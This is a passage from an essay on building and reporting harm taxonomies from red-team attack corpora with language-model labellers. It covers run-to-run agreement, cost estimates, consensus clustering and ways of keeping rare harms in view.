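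The danger is that anyone can defend any list of categories by calling it useful, and Baumann and colleagues' results show how much freedom that would give an analyst with a conclusion in mind. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a bad definition that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety. The best answer is that a list can fail to serve its purpose, and others can check this if the team states the purpose before seeing the categories.

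This defence doesn't cover differences that come only from the seed. A charity that needs a category for partner abuse should ask for one, because otherwise the seed may determine whether it gets one.

Some qualitative researchers don't seek agreement between coders at all. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher develops themes through close reading and examines how their own background shapes the result. Braun and Clarke, who developed the approach, treat subjectivity as a resource and reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026). Someone who has worked with abuse victims might see control over a partner in attacks 4 and 5, where a security engineer sees an insult and a privacy breach, and a reliability score shouldn't penalise either reading as an error.

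This argument is hard to extend to a labeller model. Braun and Clarke helped write an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. They hold that such analysis requires a subjective, reflexive human researcher. Changing the seed doesn't give the model a different life experience to reflect on, so a team can't excuse an unstable taxonomy by citing Braun and Clarke.

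Two replies to the letter are more open to AI. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that rejecting AI entirely could cut qualitative research off from new methods, and they favour critical engagement. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but thinks the important distinction is between analysis led by AI and analysis led by people.

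Disagreement between runs could even help if a person leads the analysis. The analyst could treat run A's and run B's lists as suggestions, go back to the attacks, and defend a set of themes as their own interpretation. But a figure based on that interpretation, such as "12% of attacks seek private information", wouldn't be a neutral measurement, because another careful reader could arrive at 7% without making a mistake.

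## Building and reporting a taxonomy from many runs

A team can measure how much its list of harms depends on arbitrary choices by varying those choices and comparing the resulting lists. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have used on texts other than red-team attacks.

### A grid of 45 runs

1. Fix the corpus and the question. Every prompt should ask the same thing, such as "What harm does the attacker seek?", in different words. If one prompt asked about harm and another about technique, the lists would differ for a good reason.
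2. Choose five seeds, three wordings of the prompt and three labeller models, and run every combination. This makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 runs.
3. Compare every run with every other, which makes 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 comparisons. For each pair, calculate the ARI and match the categories by members and by name, using thresholds set in advance.
4. Count how many runs contain each category.
5. Sort the 990 comparisons by what differs between the two runs, and average the agreement in each group.

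If the labeller model reads the attacks in sequence, the seed should also set their order, because shuffling alone increased TopicGPT's list from 79 topics to 118.

The last step shows which choice causes the most disagreement. The ARIs in this table are invented:

| What differs between the two runs | Comparisons | Average ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 90 | 0.80 |
| Prompt | 45 | 0.72 |
| Model | 45 | 0.85 |
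| Seed and prompt | 180 | 0.62 |
| Seed and model | 180 | 0.76 |
| Prompt and model | 90 | 0.70 |
| All three | 360 | 0.60 |

A labeller model can give different answers even when the seed stays the same, so the "prompt" row also includes some chance variation. It is therefore fairer to start from pairs with different seeds, which average 0.80, than to compare only the first three rows. Changing both seed and prompt lowers the average to 0.62, while changing both seed and model lowers it only to 0.76. This team should therefore work on its prompt first, perhaps by defining "harm" more precisely. With only three wordings, it should also check whether one of them causes most of the drop.

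The 990 comparisons are not independent, because each run takes part in 44 of them. In a design like Clio's, the prompts and models may only name clusters that k-means has already formed. The 45 runs would then contain just five different sets of base clusters, one for each seed. At that level, 180 of the comparisons would have an ARI of exactly 1, and the other 810 would consist of ten distinct comparisons, each appearing 81 times. In that case, the team should compare the higher levels of the hierarchy, which do depend on the names.

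A report should also break down reappearance rates by prompt and model. Suppose two categories each appear in 15 of the 45 runs. "Manipulate or spy on a partner" appears in all 15 runs of one model and in none of the others, while "Write fake reviews" appears in five runs of each model. The partner category is stable within that one model, and someone should read the attacks to check whether the other two models are missing a real category. The fake-reviews category might depend on the seed, or a single prompt might account for all 15 appearances.

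A team with less money could change one thing at a time from a default run, which takes nine runs (five seeds, two more prompts and two more models). But this would miss problems that appear only in certain combinations, such as a prompt that two models follow correctly and the third does not.

### What it would cost

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so 45 complete runs would cost about $2,200. Summarizing the conversations accounts for $45.00 of the cost of each run, and the summaries don't depend on the clustering seed or the model that names the clusters. A team that summarized its attacks once and reused the results would pay $45.00 for the summaries and $3.81 for each run, or about $216 in total.

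This is probably too low. The estimate allows about 1,000 input tokens for naming each cluster, enough for ten summaries of 100 tokens, whereas Clio's naming prompt contains 100 summaries. At that length, naming would cost about $31 per run instead of $4. These are the totals for 45 runs under both assumptions:

| | Published estimate | With 100 summaries per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat every step in every run | $2,196 | $3,411 |
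| Summarize once for each of three prompts | $306 | $1,521 |
| Summarize once | $216 | $1,431 |

A corpus the size of Anthropic's red-team collection would cost about 40% as much, if the attacks were of similar length.

There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate for Clio, but token prices have fallen. Clio's estimate used an input price of $3 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for cached input with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is 5% of the normal input price, so the normal price must be $2. In 2025, Anthropic offered a 50% discount on batched requests, and its current price list still includes a batch discount. Batches suit this work because the model can write each summary or cluster name without waiting for the others.

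TopicGPT uses a labeller model that proposes categories directly. In 2026, Löwe and Silcock put the cost of running it once on their seven collections, about 82,000 mostly short texts, at $97 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5-mini. Running it 45 times would cost about $4,400. Assigning the texts to categories made up $66 of the $97, so a team that compared only the lists of category names would pay about $1,400 for the 45 runs, but it couldn't calculate an ARI.

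### Combining the groups

A safety team needs one list it can use, not 45. Consensus clustering builds one from the partitions and ignores the names. It starts with a co-association matrix, which has an entry for every pair of attacks:

Co-association = runs that group the two attacks together / runs that assign both to a category

Take runs A and B from the earlier example and add a run E, which groups attacks 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 and 11–12. For the attacks that involve deception, the matrix is:

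| | Doctor's note, essay (8, 9) | Café review (10) | Mayor story, onion juice (11, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's note, essay (8, 9) | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Café review (10) | 2/3 | | 2/3 |
| Mayor story, onion juice (11, 12) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The team then clusters the attacks again, treating pairs with a high co-association as close. One rule is to link any two attacks that more than half of the runs grouped together. This links the café review to attacks 8 and 9 and also to 11 and 12, so all five end up in one category, although only run B grouped the doctor's note with the mayor story.

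A stricter rule merges two groups only if the average co-association between their members is above one half. The average between attacks 8–10 and attacks 11–12 is 0.44, so these groups stay separate. The café review could equally well have joined the mayor story and the onion juice, because the two options tie at 2/3. The team should report it as borderline instead of letting the software break the tie.

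The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the corpus. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks would produce about 759 million pairs, so a team with a much larger corpus might have to build the matrix from a sample. The new groups have no names. Asking a labeller model to name them would bring back some of the randomness, so the team could instead name each group after the most similar category from the original runs.

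Consensus also can't correct an error that every run makes, such as merging the address and partner requests in the corpus with groups at 0, 3 and 10.

### Combining the categories

Hoyle and colleagues combined whole topics from ten runs. Their method, called an ensemble, works as follows:

1. Pool the topics from all the runs. Ten runs with 50 topics each give 500.
2. Measure the distance between every two topics twice, once from their rankings of words and once from their rankings of documents.
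3. Combine the two as λ × word distance + (1 − λ) × document distance, where the analyst chooses a λ between 0 and 1.
4. Cluster the topics, so that each cluster contains versions of the same topic from different runs.
5. Average the word scores and document scores in each cluster. Each set of averages is one topic of the ensemble.

An ensemble of ten runs matched human categories better than the median of those runs in 97% of 400 tests, which covered different models, collections, numbers of topics and measures. It always beat the worst run and sometimes beat the best. This is useful because a team without human labels can't tell which of its runs is best. The tests compared each ensemble with human labels, not with another ensemble built from ten new runs. They are good evidence that combining runs improves how well the result matches human categories, but they don't directly show that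 it makes the list more repeatable.

A team could apply this method to harm categories by replacing the word distance with a distance between names and definitions, and the document distance with 1 minus the Jaccard index. In runs A, B and E, the categories about private information contain attacks 5–7, 6–7 and 5–7, respectively. Attack 5, the request to read a partner's messages, is in two of the three, so averaging gives it a score of 2/3 in the combined category.

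But run B's "Manipulate or spy on a partner" has no counterpart in the other runs, so it forms its own cluster, where attack 5 scores 1. Assigning each attack to its highest-scoring category would then put attack 5 under partner abuse because of a single run. If the team instead divided by the total number of runs, the score would be 1/3 and attack 5 would stay under privacy. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but the team should make it deliberately.

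In Löwe and Silcock's method, six or seven copies of a language model each read a random sample of texts and draft a list of categories, and another model merges the lists. Before merging two categories, it reads a few texts from each to check that they describe the same thing. This is a good check for any method that matches categories by name.

More drafts didn't always help. Across the seven collections, the total error in the number of categories fell from 50 with two or three drafts to 21 with six or seven, then rose to 58 with eight or nine. The paper suggests that too many conflicting drafts overwhelm the merging model. That may be true, but each total came from one run per collection. Across three seeds of the standard procedure, the number of categories for the forum titles alone had a standard deviation of 20, so chance could explain much of the difference.

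### Voting and filtering

Once the list of categories is final, repeating the classification can also make the assignments more consistent. For the AI Model Risk Catalog, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every risk three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice for that risk. The results agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

If each answer were correct 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be correct 90% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its errors, and Rao and colleagues don't compare the votes with single answers, so the actual gain is unknown. Voting also doesn't change which categories are on the list.

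With several categories to choose from, all three answers can differ, leaving no majority. The counts should still include those attacks. They are good candidates for a person to read, because the disagreement may mean that they fit no category well.

The simplest way to handle unstable categories is to drop them. Paris and colleagues dropped the eight topics that fell below their stability threshold of 0.63, which was reasonable because they wanted the topics most representative of their articles. But the filter removed real subjects along with any noise. The eight included open globe injuries, kidney and prostate surgery (0.57), and spinal surgery (0.56), which are all recognisable medical subjects.

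### Keeping rare harms

The main objection to consensus is that it can delete a rare but severe harm. Suppose a category for partner abuse has a 40% chance of appearing in any one run. If a team does 45 independent runs and keeps only the categories that appear in a majority, the chance of keeping this category is about 9%, even though it would appear in about 18 of the runs on average. Consensus lists are more repeatable than single runs partly because they leave out the same categories each time.

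Cleaning up a single list carries the same risk. When Pham and colleagues had three people check TopicGPT's topics for the congressional bills, cleaning reduced the share of problem topics, such as duplicates and overly narrow ones, from 70% to 32%, but it also removed the tiny "Culture" category. They consider such a loss acceptable for some purposes and recommend trying several thresholds. A category with the same share of Anthropic's corpus would contain about 27 attacks. Losing that category would matter far more if it held requests for help with a poisoning than if it held insults.

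Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts, so that nobody can identify a person from a cluster's description. This makes sense for private conversations, but in a red-team corpus the same rule would discard the work of a single attacker who found a weakness that nobody else had tried. A team that is allowed to read its own attacks has less need for the rule and could turn it off.

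A team can keep its main list short without losing rare harms by putting every category that misses the consensus threshold on a separate review list. Two existing systems do something similar. Löwe and Silcock's merging model keeps a category that appears in only one draft but marks it as less certain. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, codes that fit no theme go into a pool. Whenever the pool reaches 20 codes, the model reads 12 at random and can add new themes. The researchers keep any codes that still don't fit as part of the record.

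For red-team attacks, the review could work like this:

1. List every rare category with its attacks, the number of runs in which it appeared, and the prompts and models that produced it. Add clusters that were too small to keep, outliers, and attacks without a majority vote.
2. Put the most serious ones first, however few attacks they contain. A model can help with the order. Claude's ratings of how concerning 200 conversations were had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in Tamkin and colleagues' tests. It might still underrate a harm it doesn't recognise, so people should eventually read the whole list.
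3. Read the original attacks, not just the summaries. Clio's summaries were accurate for 96% of those 200 conversations, and most of the errors were in long conversations where the summary left out some of the requests.
4. Search the rest of the corpus for similar attacks, because the runs may have spread them over several larger categories.
5. Add the category to the taxonomy, make it a subcategory of another one, or reject it and record why.

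Two people should make these decisions. When Rao and colleagues removed duplicate risks from their catalog, one proposed the removals and another checked them independently. They kept a risk that resembled another if it added useful detail, such as a problem specific to one model. Keeping such entries is a good rule for rare harms too, since a specific entry is easier to test than a general one.

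Having people read the attacks could easily cost more than the computing. If 45 runs produced 200 distinct rare categories and reviewers read ten attacks from each, they would read 2,000 attacks, many of them unpleasant. A team could read fewer from categories that look like obvious duplicates, but I wouldn't require a category to appear in a minimum number of runs before it is reviewed, since that would bring back the original problem.

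The review list can contain only harms that at least one run separated out. To find harms that every run merged into a larger category, reviewers can read a random sample from each big category. If a tenth of the attacks under "privacy violations" were about spying on partners, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such attack.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a list of harms without knowing how the team produced it and how much it varied. This table shows what a report should include, with invented results:

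| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Corpus and question | 10,000 attacks by 200 people; "What harm does the attacker seek?" |
| Settings | Embedding model, number of clusters, seeds, full prompts, temperature, matching thresholds |
| Labeller models | Exact versions, reasoning settings and dates of use |
| Runs | 45 planned, 45 completed |
| Agreement | Average ARI of 0.80 with a new seed, 0.62 with a new seed and prompt |
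| Reappearance rates | Privacy in 43 of 45 runs; partner abuse in 15, all with one model |
| Outliers | 9% to 14% of attacks fit no category, depending on the run |
| Rare categories | 60 reviewed, 12 added, 48 rejected with reasons |
| Unseen attacks | 91% of 1,000 fit a category |

The dates matter because a provider may update a model without changing its name. A team that has to keep some settings secret, as Anthropic does with Clio's number of clusters, can still publish the agreement and the reappearance rates.

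The treatment of outliers can affect the results more than any other choice. One of Löwe and Silcock's collections contains 1,000 requests that fit none of its 150 human categories. One run of their system assigned only 109 of these to categories, while another assigned 711, partly by creating new categories such as general knowledge and household advice. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the ARI with the human labels was 0.229, but only 0.014 when they left those requests out. Both figures belong in the report, because the lower one alone would make the system look far more stable than it was.

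Testing the finished list on unseen attacks shows whether it describes more than the texts it was built from. Löwe and Silcock build this test into their system. A model assigns each new text to one of the draft categories or to none, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The system also searches for texts resembling the description of any category with fewer than five assignments, so that small categories are tested too. It normally accepts a taxonomy once more than 85% of the new texts fit and the average confidence for every category is at least 4.

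That threshold is too generous for a list of harms if nobody looks at the remaining 15%. If the unseen attacks were a random tenth of Anthropic's corpus, many would come from the same prolific workers who wrote the rest, some from the same templates, so almost any list would appear to cover them well. It would be better to set aside everything written by certain attackers, or to collect new attacks from other people. If 90 of 1,000 such attacks fit no category, someone should read all 90, because they are the most likely to reveal a harm missing from the list.
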